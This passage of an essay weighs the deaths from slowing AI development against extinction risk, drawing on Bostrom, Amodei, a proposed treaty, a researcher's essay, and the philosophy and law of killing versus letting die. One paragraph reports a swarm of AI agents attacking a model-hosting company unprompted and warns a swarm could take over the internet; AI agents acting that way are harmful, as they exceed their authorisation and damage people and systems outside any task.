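He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, causing a dangerous rush of progress once it ended. A temporary halt might become permanent. For these reasons he is most comfortable with a pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He is warier of a government moratorium,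 and warier still of some features of an international ban, because a ban that worked might last forever. But he notes that the leading company is now only a few months ahead, which leaves it little time for extra precautions.

Bostrom condenses the paper's advice to "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should move quickly towards the capability but be ready to slow down before using it widely. Some of the coverage was less careful. Futurism's full headline calls extinction "a Risk We Have to Take", which is stronger than anything Bostrom claims. NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years* led with the lifespan, though it later explained that the number was projected from a hypothetical end to ageing.

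Bostrom again presented both sides in the a16z interview. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років*, which relied on Business Insider, he said that extra time could make advanced AI safer, but that millions of people die in each year of delay. Andreessen could agree with the second point, but Bostrom weighs those deaths against the possible gain in safety, and he doesn't make the claims about blame that Andreessen's accusation depends on.

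### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could, more generally, stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at the launch. If so, the go/no-go model gives the same score to two different events. In one, superintelligence has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the other, somebody kills 97 percent of the population for certain, and the remaining 3 percent get 1,400 years each. Both give an average of 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch. Almost everybody would regard the mass killing as monstrous, so the objector concludes that a higher average doesn't show that the gamble is acceptable.

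When a reader raised this objection, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out the distribution of years between people and the declining value of extra years, which is why he built the other models. This is a reasonable defence of the model but a weaker one of the paper, whose abstract says that high catastrophe probabilities are often "worth accepting". That claim goes beyond life expectancy, even if the probabilities he has in mind are lower than 97 percent.

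He also said that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the results were equally good or bad. Many people will agree, but a company that launches a superintelligence is acting, and it is hard to see why the launch should count as merely letting progress continue. And if allowing deaths is less serious than causing them, people who slow AI and so allow deaths from disease can use the same defence.

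His remaining reply was that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians object to. This distinguishes the two cases, but it favours the gamble only because everyone is equal if everyone dies, and most egalitarians would not prefer that to 3 percent of people surviving.

The objector pointed out that the problem remains in the more elaborate models, at whatever risk is left when they favour launching. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work lowers it by 5 percent a year, for example, Bostrom's timing formula favours launching when the risk is still about 32 percent. On a strictly person-affecting view, launching then is just as good as killing 32 percent of humanity so that the rest can live for centuries. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think launching is worse, because the survivors of the killing could have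 children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave no one to do so.

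## The case for slowing AI although people will die in the meantime

Some people who want AI to develop more slowly ask for a year or two, others ask for decades, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked only for the means to slow down later. The longer the delay, the more deaths its supporters have to justify. If each day of slowdown postponed the end of all death by a day, a one-year slowdown would lead to about 64 million deaths, based on United Nations projections, and a halt until 2050 would lead to about 1.9 billion.

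### An extra year or two

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, accepts almost everything accelerationists say about medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

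Amodei nevertheless wants companies to improve their models more slowly. AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and he fears that progress will outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack hurt no one, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they gained "even an extra year or two" and spent it on safety research.

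A delay of that length could lead to many more deaths like his father's. If AI were going to cure heart disease and cancer and a slowdown delayed the cures by a year, up to 32 million people would die of diseases that were about to become curable. Amodei doesn't draw this conclusion when he asks for the extra time. The drawbacks he considers at that point are losing commercial advantage and America's lead in AI, and he thinks companies could avoid both by coordinating.

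He does say that "pacing" doesn't mean halting progress, so the delay to medicine might be shorter than the word "slowdown" suggests. He also thinks extra time is worth having only if researchers can use it. In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

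In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most from powerful systems. But he would usually pause after they build superintelligence, while Amodei wants the time before models reach "critical levels of capability".

Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, whose signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and stressed that it was not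 a call to change the pace now. Granting the request would not delay any cures, so the signatories are not responsible for any deaths until somebody uses the tools, though an accelerationist might reply that governments tend to use the powers they have.

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the people who build it can change the odds.

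Amodei thinks the benefits of AI count against a pause but don't rule out a slowdown. This makes sense if the first year or two of extra time would make AI much safer and later years would add little.

### Many years, or decades

Others who want a slowdown think a year or two would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If those failed, he would want America to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

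At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a treaty for a much longer halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. Nobody could train a new model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would monitor them. Some models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, were already slightly over the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, but the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, so medical researchers would be limited to roughly the general models they had when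 it took effect.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They list this with other drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead and losses for industry and financial markets. The list doesn't include deaths, though some of the forgone capabilities might have saved lives. They justify all these drawbacks by arguing that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

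They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. Accelerationists will not find this comparison persuasive, since Andreessen regards the obstruction of nuclear power as a catastrophic mistake. The comparison also leaves out what people lose by waiting. If a regulator keeps a reactor closed, other power stations can usually supply the electricity, but nothing available today could replace a superintelligence that ended ageing.

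The 10 percent figure also doesn't justify a halt of decades if only people now alive count and superintelligence would end all death. Launching at once would then cause 830 million expected deaths, or 10 percent of 8.3 billion people. The United Nations projects about that many deaths in the next 12 years. A longer halt would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed the danger completely.

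Scher and colleagues can reply that the danger is much greater than 10 percent. They begin with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to extinction, then use the lower figure to show that less worried readers should still want a halt. If the risk were 90 percent, a halt until 2050 that removed it would be well worth it on the same assumptions. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the halt, but an immediate launch would probably kill everyone.

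### A researcher who might need the cure

Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, could die because of a slowdown in AI development. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and at about the same time she met a researcher who shared her dream of using AI to detect cancer. She opens her June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, with this story.

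Pierson expects AI to help cancer research, but not to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the dangers of rushing the most capable systems, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026). She points to clinical trials, limited biological data and ethical limits on experiments, which do not hold back AI in chess or coding. She therefore rejects the forecast that makes Amodei's slowdown look so harmful, though both want AI to go more slowly.

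Her three obstacles don't all support her equally well. Long trials are the weakest, because a delay in discovering a drug still delays treatment, however long the trials take. The shortage of data is a better reason, because a cleverer model can't learn much about a tumour from measurements that nobody has taken. The ethical limits are a better reason too, because doctors can't try millions of drugs on patients the way a chess program can play millions of games against itself. An accelerationist could answer that a superintelligence might need far less data and far fewer experiments than people do. But that would help patients only if the companies built one, and superintelligence is what people who want a slowdown fear most.

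Pierson can accept a higher risk of cancer for herself, but not on behalf of other patients. A man with a year to live might reasonably prefer the gamble of faster AI. Still, her essay is a good answer to Andreessen's suggestion that people who want deceleration want "more suffering and death". She is one of the people faster AI might save, and she wants it to slow down because she fears what else it might do.

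### One percentage point against ten million years

None of these writers bases their case mainly on people who have not been born yet. The best-known argument based on them is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published more than two decades before his case for hurrying. Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could support people with the energy of the stars, most of which now goes to waste, so each century of delay in settling other stars means that fewer people ever live.

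He estimates that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, they could support 10²³ people at a time, and he spreads that number over the roughly three billion seconds in a century. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

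Bostrom argues that the size of the future makes preventing extinction even more important than avoiding delay. He acknowledges that the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming argument for speed, but points out that a civilisation that dies out never settles the stars. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The sum behind that figure is short. Suppose that civilisation could last T years and produce the same value in each of them. A delay of d years loses d years' worth of value. Lowering the probability of extinction by Δ gains, on average, Δ × T years' worth. The two are equal when

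d = Δ × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts only one billion years (T) and a delay lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point (Δ = 0.01), the longest justified delay (d) is 10 million years. On this reasoning, a 30-year halt would be justified if it lowered the probability of extinction by just three in 100 million.

Bostrom's argument is aimed at utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being, but he says it also works for anyone who adds up value across people and doesn't care much less about the distant future. Applied to AI, the argument also depends on what happens after humanity dies. He defines an existential risk as one that would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently limit its potential. An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself. Whether that would be a loss on the scale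 he has in mind depends on whether the AI's future would be worth having, for example whether it would contain beings with good lives.

This reply to Andreessen is too easy, because it would justify a slowdown whether 60 million people died each year or six billion. Both numbers are negligible next to ten trillion lives a second. It would also justify ten million years of avoidable disease, about 400,000 generations, to gain one percentage point of safety. A utilitarian may accept that, but many other people would conclude that the argument is wrong in how it counts people who will never exist.

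### Counting only the living

On a person-affecting view, it is a mistake to count people who are never born. One percentage point of extinction risk then amounts to 83 million expected deaths, while a year's delay would lead to at most about 64 million. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify a delay of about 16 months, compared with 10 million years if future people are counted.

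Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and gave two answers, depending on whether living people could survive to enjoy the distant future. If almost none could, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life on average. He compared the scale of this disaster to that of poverty, hunger and disease, and thought that preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of great medical or technological breakthroughs in our lifetimes below about 1 percent. If some people alive today might survive for an extremely long time, they have far more to lose from extinction, but also far more to lose by dying of old age just before the breakthrough. Someone who counts only the interests of people alive now should then weigh speed against safety. Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies this trade-off.

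The table shows how much a slowdown would have to reduce the probability of extinction to be worth the lives lost in the meantime. The third column assumes that superintelligence would otherwise end all death immediately, so its figures are upper limits. The last column uses Bostrom's 2003 argument and assumes a future of one billion years.

| Length of slowdown | Deaths during it | Fall in risk needed if only the living count | Fall in risk needed if all future people count |
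|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64 million | 0.8 percentage points | 1 in a billion |
| 2 years | 128 million | 1.5 percentage points | 2 in a billion |
| Until 2050 | 1.9 billion | about 21 percentage points | 24 in a billion |

So a short slowdown can be justified without counting future generations. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. If he meant that everyone would die, a two-year slowdown that cut the risk from 10 percent to 8 percent would, in expectation, save more people now alive than would die because of the delay. Amodei expects a slowdown to reduce the risk greatly, so a drop of two percentage points is a modest requirement.

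But he may have meant a lesser catastrophe. If it killed one person in ten, the same slowdown would have to lower its probability by about 15 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk at the lower end of his range. People who defend a slowdown by counting lives therefore need to say how many people they think AI might kill and how likely that is.

A slowdown is easier to justify if AI would do less for medicine. Suppose AI would cure many diseases without ending ageing, and that each person who died during a year's delay would otherwise have lived ten more years. The delay would mean the loss of about 640 million years of life. One percentage point of extinction risk would mean an expected loss of 3.3 billion years, because extinction also kills the young. A one-year slowdown would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only 0.2 points.

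There are also positions between ignoring future generations and letting them outweigh everything. Someone might think that the loss of everyone who would have lived later is about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive now. Extinction would then be twice as bad as it is on the person-affecting view, and a one-year slowdown would have to lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.8 to be justified. Someone with this view would still reject a halt until 2050 if the risk were only 5 percent.

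## Whether slowing AI is killing, letting die or stopping a rescue

Calculations like these count every death equally. If a slowdown leads to a million deaths from cancer and prevents a million deaths in an AI disaster, the two cancel out. Many people would object that killing is worse than failing to save. On their view, a company whose AI wipes out a city has killed people, while a government that delays a cure has only failed to save people. If they are right, "a form of murder" is the wrong description of a slowdown even if Andreessen's causal claim is true.

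Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify. The doctrine gives people who slow AI a weaker defense than they might hope for, because someone who forbids others to build AI is not just standing by.

### Why killing seems harder to justify

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard, 2024) describes a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men to hospital. She sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die, so it seems permissible for her to drive on. But suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. Hardly anyone thinks she may do that, though in both versions one man dies and two live.

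The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which compares two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto one where a single man is working. In the other, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge punishes someone for a crime. The judge can't find the culprit, so he could save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Most of us think the driver should steer towards the one man, but that the judge must not execute the innocent man.

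Foot explained this by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help five. Foot thought letting someone die can be a serious wrong, since a man can murder his child by starvation as well as by poison. But she thought we clearly distinguish between letting people in poor countries starve, which most of us do, and sending them poisoned food.

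Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. Even philosophers who take the distinction seriously can find it puzzling. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, considered a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die, and doubted that how someone acts on one occasion "matters more in moral terms than the whole of the life" that would be lost.

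But Woollard argues that without the distinction, morality would be either far more permissive than we suppose, allowing us to kill to protect our own projects, or far more demanding, requiring constant sacrifices to save strangers. An accelerationist who says that slowing AI is as bad as killing, because letting people die always is, has to accept one of these conclusions. On that view, an investor who put a million dollars into a software company instead of children's vaccines would be as guilty as a senator who voted for a pause. A consequentialist would also have to approve of any slowdown that prevented more deaths than it led to, if nothing better was available.

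### Two men at a bathtub

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels gave the best-known argument against the distinction between killing and letting die. The American Medical Association held that doctors may sometimes stop treating a dying patient but may never kill one. Rachels thought this could be cruel, since a patient in unbearable pain may suffer longer after treatment stops than after a lethal injection.

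To show that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the boy. Jones sneaks in to do the same, but sees his cousin slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches the boy drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels saw no moral difference between them, and thought it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he only let the boy die. He concluded that most real killings are worse than most real cases of letting die because of other things, such as the killer's motive.

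The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several replies. Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them, so one pair of matched cases can't prove that it never matters. Frances Kamm doubted that the two cases are matched. She thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

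Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful for the dispute about AI. He said that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that an unjustified act may be equally bad on either side of it. The police can enter your home without permission for reasons that would not excuse a neighbour, but if they break in for no good reason, they behave at least as badly as a neighbour who did the same.

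If Quinn is right, people who slow AI can't escape blame just by showing that they let people die rather than killed them. Someone who blocked a cure because he wanted patients to die would be like Jones. So Andreessen's suggestion that his opponents want more people to die would matter a lot if it were true. For people who slow AI without wanting anyone to die, the distinction between killing and letting die affects how good their reason has to be.

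### Whether the distinction is a bias

Another objection to the doctrine is that people favour it because of a flaw in how they think. Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful omissions more leniently than equally harmful acts "omission bias", a name that assumes the tendency is a mistake. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels accepted that if killing and letting die are equally bad, some of our intuitions must be wrong, but he replied that intuitions may reflect "nothing more than our prejudices or selfishness or cultural conditioning". People in rich countries have a selfish reason to think that letting strangers starve is a small matter.

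Some critics also rely on an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between a plan under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, and 78 percent chose the gamble. Both groups had the same options, described in terms of lives saved for the first group and deaths for the second.

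Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. Killing usually looks like a loss and letting die like a missed gain, so the doctrine that killing is worse than letting die might come from the same bias. The experiment didn't compare killing with letting die, however, so it is only indirect evidence.

Kamm answered with a case in which everybody faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for protection against a plague of poisonous snakes, and she can get there in time only by running over a healthy man in the road. The five will die without that protection, and the man will die if she hits him. Running him over still seems wrong, so aversion to loss can't be the whole explanation.

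The experiment is a bigger problem for arguments about AI than for the doctrine. A cure that somebody might have found in 2035 can be described as something a slowdown takes away from patients or as something they never get. Andreessen's phrase "the AI that was prevented from existing" encourages people to see it as a loss. A supporter of a pause would describe the same events as a delayed benefit. Whether the deaths feel like killings may depend on which description people hear first.

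Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that judging behaviour to be morally bad also influences whether people call it doing or allowing. Somebody who already thinks a slowdown is foolish may therefore be readier to call it killing, and then treat that word as a reason to condemn it. Colombo defends the distinction between doing and allowing as a useful rule of thumb, but thinks it is less reliable in cases that are unusual or lack detail. A worldwide ban on a technology that nobody has built is an unusual case with few details.

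### An act that only lets people die

Forbidding something is an act, but the person who forbids it doesn't necessarily do the harm that results. Suppose your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village. You phone him to stop the payment, and the villagers die. The phone call is an act, yet most people would say that you let the villagers die. An omission can also do harm rather than allow it. Foot's example was an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

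Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how an agent is related to the chain of events that ends in harm. Someone who starts the chain does harm, while someone who fails to stop it, or removes an obstacle that was holding it back, allows harm. Quinn disagreed about removing obstacles, because he thought an agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act.

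Fiona Woollard developed Foot's idea in her book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, which Blair (2015) reviews. Suppose a man is inside a car on a slope above a cliff. If you push the car over, you do harm. If the car is already rolling and you fail to put a rock in its way, you allow harm. You also allow harm if you move a rock that happened to be in its path. But if the man had put his own rock there to protect himself, you do harm by moving it, because the barrier was his. You also do harm if the rock belongs to someone else who legitimately put it there to protect him.

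She also bases her defence of the doctrine on ownership. Your body would hardly be yours if other people were allowed to damage it whenever that would do more good than harm, so there must be strict limits on doing harm. The same is true if you had to use it to help anyone whose need was greater, so you must often be free to let harm happen. She still thinks we have to make large sacrifices in rare emergencies and smaller regular contributions to people in need.

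One of Blair's objections shows how hard it would be to apply this account to AI. Woollard says that an absence can be part of a harmful chain if it is contrary to what people take for granted. A killer who sucks the oxygen out of a room does harm because we expect rooms to contain air. Blair asks what she would say about a war in which one kind of bomb removes the oxygen so regularly that people have come to expect it. Her account would seem to imply that the bomber merely allows the suffocation, which is absurd. The same problem could arise with medicine. Nobody today takes a cure for ageing for granted, so banning one would count as allowing deaths. If advertising persuaded everyone that the cure was coming, the same ban might count as doing harm, though neither the ban nor the patients' illness had changed.

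### Holding back the lifeguard

Suppose a girl is drowning off a beach. A lifeguard runs towards a rescue boat, and a man grabs the lifeguard's arm and holds on until the girl is dead. The man didn't put the girl in the water, but he did far more than stand and watch.

Philosophers haven't agreed on how to classify such cases. They usually discuss someone who removes a safety net, a respirator or a rock, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main positions. The table extends those positions to the man on the beach.

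| Account | What the man does |
|---|---|
| Foot | Allows the death, by removing an obstacle to a drowning that was already under way |
| Quinn | Does harm, because his most direct contribution is an action |
| McMahan | Does harm, because he blocks help that someone else was providing |
| Woollard | Does harm, because the lifeguard had put her own strength and skill at the girl's service |
| Hanser | Prevents a rescue, which is neither killing nor letting die |
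| Barry and Øverland | Enables harm, which is harder to justify than letting die but easier than killing |

Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved differs from both killing and letting die. He thought it was morally equivalent to letting die, other things being equal, but worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who withholds it. The man on the beach who stops the lifeguard has no right to her body or her boat, so Hanser can condemn him without calling him a killer. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place such acts between killing and letting die. An experimental study by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found that ordinary people also treat removing a barrier as different from killing and from letting die.

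Kamm's account of letting die explains why the man who holds back the lifeguard seems worse than a bystander. She says that someone you let die loses only the life he would have had with your help. The girl would have lived with the lifeguard's help, not the man's, so he can't say he was only withholding something of his own. He also wrongs the lifeguard by using force.

Who owns the boat can change this. If the man owns the only boat and refuses to lend it, he lets the girl die. He may be as wicked as Jones, but he hasn't stopped anyone from using what was theirs. If the boat belongs to the girl and he rows off in it, he comes much closer to killing her. The builders of AI own their models, and sick people's only claim to those models is their need. On Woollard's account, a government that stops a company from training a model therefore takes nothing from patients, unless the company had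 committed the model to their protection. A drug company with a finished medicine ready to ship to its patients has made something like that commitment, but a company that sells a general chatbot to anyone who pays probably hasn't.

It also matters how far the rescue has progressed. If the lifeguard has already reached the girl and the man drags the lifeguard away, he is ending help that is keeping the girl alive. Similarly, on McMahan's test, someone who withdraws help lets the victim die only if he provided the help himself and it was either not yet working or needed more effort from him to continue. A firefighter who has just set up a safety net may be permitted to move it to save more people, while an enemy who pulls it away from under a falling man kills him.

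AI companies are more like a boatyard than a lifeguard on her way to the boat. They build general tools that researchers might use to find medicines, but many of their customers want those tools for other purposes. A man who closes a boatyard may make a drowning years later more likely, but it would be odd to accuse him of holding back a lifeguard.

An accelerationist could reply that the delay between the act and the death is irrelevant. Woollard makes a related point about the rescue worker, who allows Charlie's death whether she drives past while the boulder is rolling or several hours before. A man who locks up every boat in the morning, knowing that someone will need one in the afternoon, is not much better than a man who locks them up while that person is drowning. This is a good reply if we know that the rescue would have happened. With AI that is in doubt, and if there would have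 been no rescue, slowing development didn't stop one.

### Bathers in the way of the boat

Now suppose the water is full of bathers, and the lifeguard can reach the girl in time only by driving her boat through them at full speed, which would kill several people. The man grabs the lifeguard's arm, and the girl drowns. Few people would accuse him of wrongdoing.

Foot described a similar case. Doctors could save five patients by making a certain gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they can't move. They don't want him to die, and his death is of no use to them. Foot thought they still must not make the gas, because the duty not to injure him is stricter than the duty to help the others. By the same reasoning, the lifeguard must not drive through the bathers.

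Ownership and commitment only make the man's interference more or less serious, but the bathers affect whether it is wrong at all. The lifeguard has no right to run people over, so the man does not violate her rights by stopping her. The girl has a strong claim to help, but not to help that kills others, so he deprives her of nothing she was entitled to.

Foot's principle counts against the judge who framed an innocent man, but it need not count against the man who holds back the lifeguard, even if he too harms one person to protect others. The judge's victim is entitled not to be killed, whatever good his death would do, while the girl has no such claim to a rescue that would harm others. In another of Foot's examples, doctors could save several patients by killing a man and making a serum from his body. If the police stopped the doctors, the patients would die, but nobody would say that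 the police had killed them.

If advanced AI endangers bystanders, people who want to slow it can use this reasoning to argue that they are stopping a rescue that the rescuer was not entitled to attempt. But the fumes in Foot's hospital are certain to kill, whereas an AI disaster is only possible, and we don't forbid every rescue that carries a risk. Ambulances speed through towns and sometimes hit pedestrians. A man would have no excuse for blocking an ambulance over a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill someone, but he would have a very good one if its brakes had failed. Which case AI more closely resembles depends on the size of the risk. It also matters that, with AI, the bathers and the girl are largely the same people, since anyone a disaster might kill could also need a cure, and some of them might accept the danger.

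The man is excused for holding the lifeguard only until the water is clear, and meanwhile he should be shouting at the bathers to get out. If he holds her any longer, or does nothing about the bathers, he is to blame for some of the delay. Similarly, a slowdown that companies used to make AI safer would be easier to defend than one they wasted, even if both led to the same number of deaths from disease.

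### The four ways of slowing AI

In the clearest of the four cases, a company holds back its own work and, at most, lets people die. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected firms, it withheld something of its own, like the man who won't lend his boat. McMahan's test gives the same result, because the company would have been the one providing the help, and most people outside the selected group hadn't begun to rely on it. Even a company that withdraws a model hospitals already use is usually ending help that needs its continued effort, because it runs the model on its own computers. That might break a contract or a promise, but it isn't killing. It could still be a serious wrong. If a company hid a finished cure to protect sales of an older drug, "we only let them die" would be as poor a defence as it was for Jones.

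A government that forbids companies to proceed does something closer to holding back the lifeguard. For example, when an order made Anthropic take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, the models already existed, the company wanted to sell them and the state had not built them. Kamm suggests asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. Without the order, customers would have gone on using both models. So if any customer would have used them to save a life in those 18 days, the government prevented a rescue. On Quinn's and McMahan's views, that may amount to doing harm.

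A ban on models that nobody has trained yet is harder to classify. McMahan wrote about withdrawing protection, and it is unclear whether his test covers protection that doesn't exist yet. Foot would probably say that such a ban allows diseases to continue, and so would Woollard, unless someone had already committed the future model to saving patients. The ban is best described as preventing a rescue, but only if it stops a cure that would otherwise have come, and it is less serious than holding a lifeguard by the arm. A government could also slow AI by refusing to fund it, which would be letting die because the money is the government's own to spend. State action therefore doesn't always fall into the same category.

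The government's best defence is that it protects bystanders, which most people think is part of its job. A ban in one country protects them poorly if companies elsewhere carry on, just as stopping one boat does little for the bathers if others still speed through them. But those companies may also save some of the people the ban puts at risk, as another boat may reach the girl.

Under a worldwide ban, no other country would build the AI that one government blocked. Each government would be forbidding its own companies to build advanced AI, which again is preventing a rescue if AI would have provided one. Governments would also be holding back their own laboratories, which is closer to letting die. A government could not excuse itself by saying that the other members would have blocked AI anyway. Woollard discusses an assassin who shoots his victim while a colleague waits to fire if he hesitates.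 The assassin has still done the harm, even though the victim would have died anyway.

A worldwide ban would also protect bystanders most completely, so its supporters have the most deaths to justify and the best chance of justifying them. It is fairly clear that such a ban would prevent a rescue if AI really would cure fatal diseases. It is much less clear whether that would be wrong, because that depends on the danger to bystanders and on how long the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues' treaty might last for decades, and if the danger passed and the ban stayed in place, the treaty's members would be preventing a rescue that no longer put bystanders at risk.

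Someone who only campaigns for a slowdown neither kills anyone nor directly prevents a rescue. He is like someone on a beach who shouts to the lifeguard that there are bathers in the way. She can look for herself and decide, just as a legislature can examine the evidence before it votes. He shares some responsibility if she listens to him, but if he believes what he says and has good grounds for it, he has done little wrong, even if he turns out to be mistaken. A campaigner who invents the danger is much worse. He is like a man who shouts that there are sharks when he knows there are none. If the lifeguard stays ashore because she believes him, he has held her back almost as surely as if he had grabbed her arm.

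## Whether foreseen deaths make murder, and how blame is shared

Although no prosecutor is likely to charge a senator with murder for voting to pause AI, considering the charge is useful because courts have had to decide exactly how murder differs from other ways of bringing about a death.

### The legal test

In England and Wales, murder is the unlawful killing of a human being with intent to kill or cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury, according to *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. The U.S. Code defines murder under federal law as unlawful killing "with malice aforethought", though this requires neither spite nor a long-standing plan. American courts find malice in an intention to kill, but also in extreme recklessness, such as firing a gun into a crowded room. For first-degree murder, prosecutors usually have to prove premeditation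 too. The Ninth Circuit's *Murder—First Degree*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, explains that the killer must have had time to consider the killing after forming the intent.

A prosecutor would have to show that the slowdown caused a death, that the accused had a guilty state of mind, and that nothing made the killing lawful.

The prosecution would probably fail on causation. In England an act must be a substantial cause of the death but need not be the only one, so the patient's tumour wouldn't give the senator a defence. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the delay killed a particular person. Suppose everyone agreed that a drug designed by AI would have saved one in five patients with pancreatic cancer, and that the pause delayed it by a year. A statistician could say that thousands of people died because of the delay, but not which people. For any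 particular patient, there is an 80% chance that the drug would not have saved her, so no jury could be sure that the delay killed her. Criminal courts can't handle such a case well, but a moral accusation doesn't require identifying the victims.

Someone who only campaigned for the pause can also answer that the legislators who listened and then voted for it made their own choice. The CPS cites a 2007 case in which a man supplied a drug to another man, who injected it and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cleared the supplier of manslaughter because the other man was an informed adult who made his own choice.

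To be murder, a killing must also be unlawful. A legislature that bans a technology normally acts within the law, and so does a company that shelves its own product. If voting for a pause did count as killing, "it saved more lives" would be a weak defence. The Chief Coroner of England and Wales lists self-defence and defence of another person among the complete defences to murder, but these cover force against an attacker, and a cancer patient is not an attacker. A lawful ban could still be wrong, since governments have passed wicked laws.

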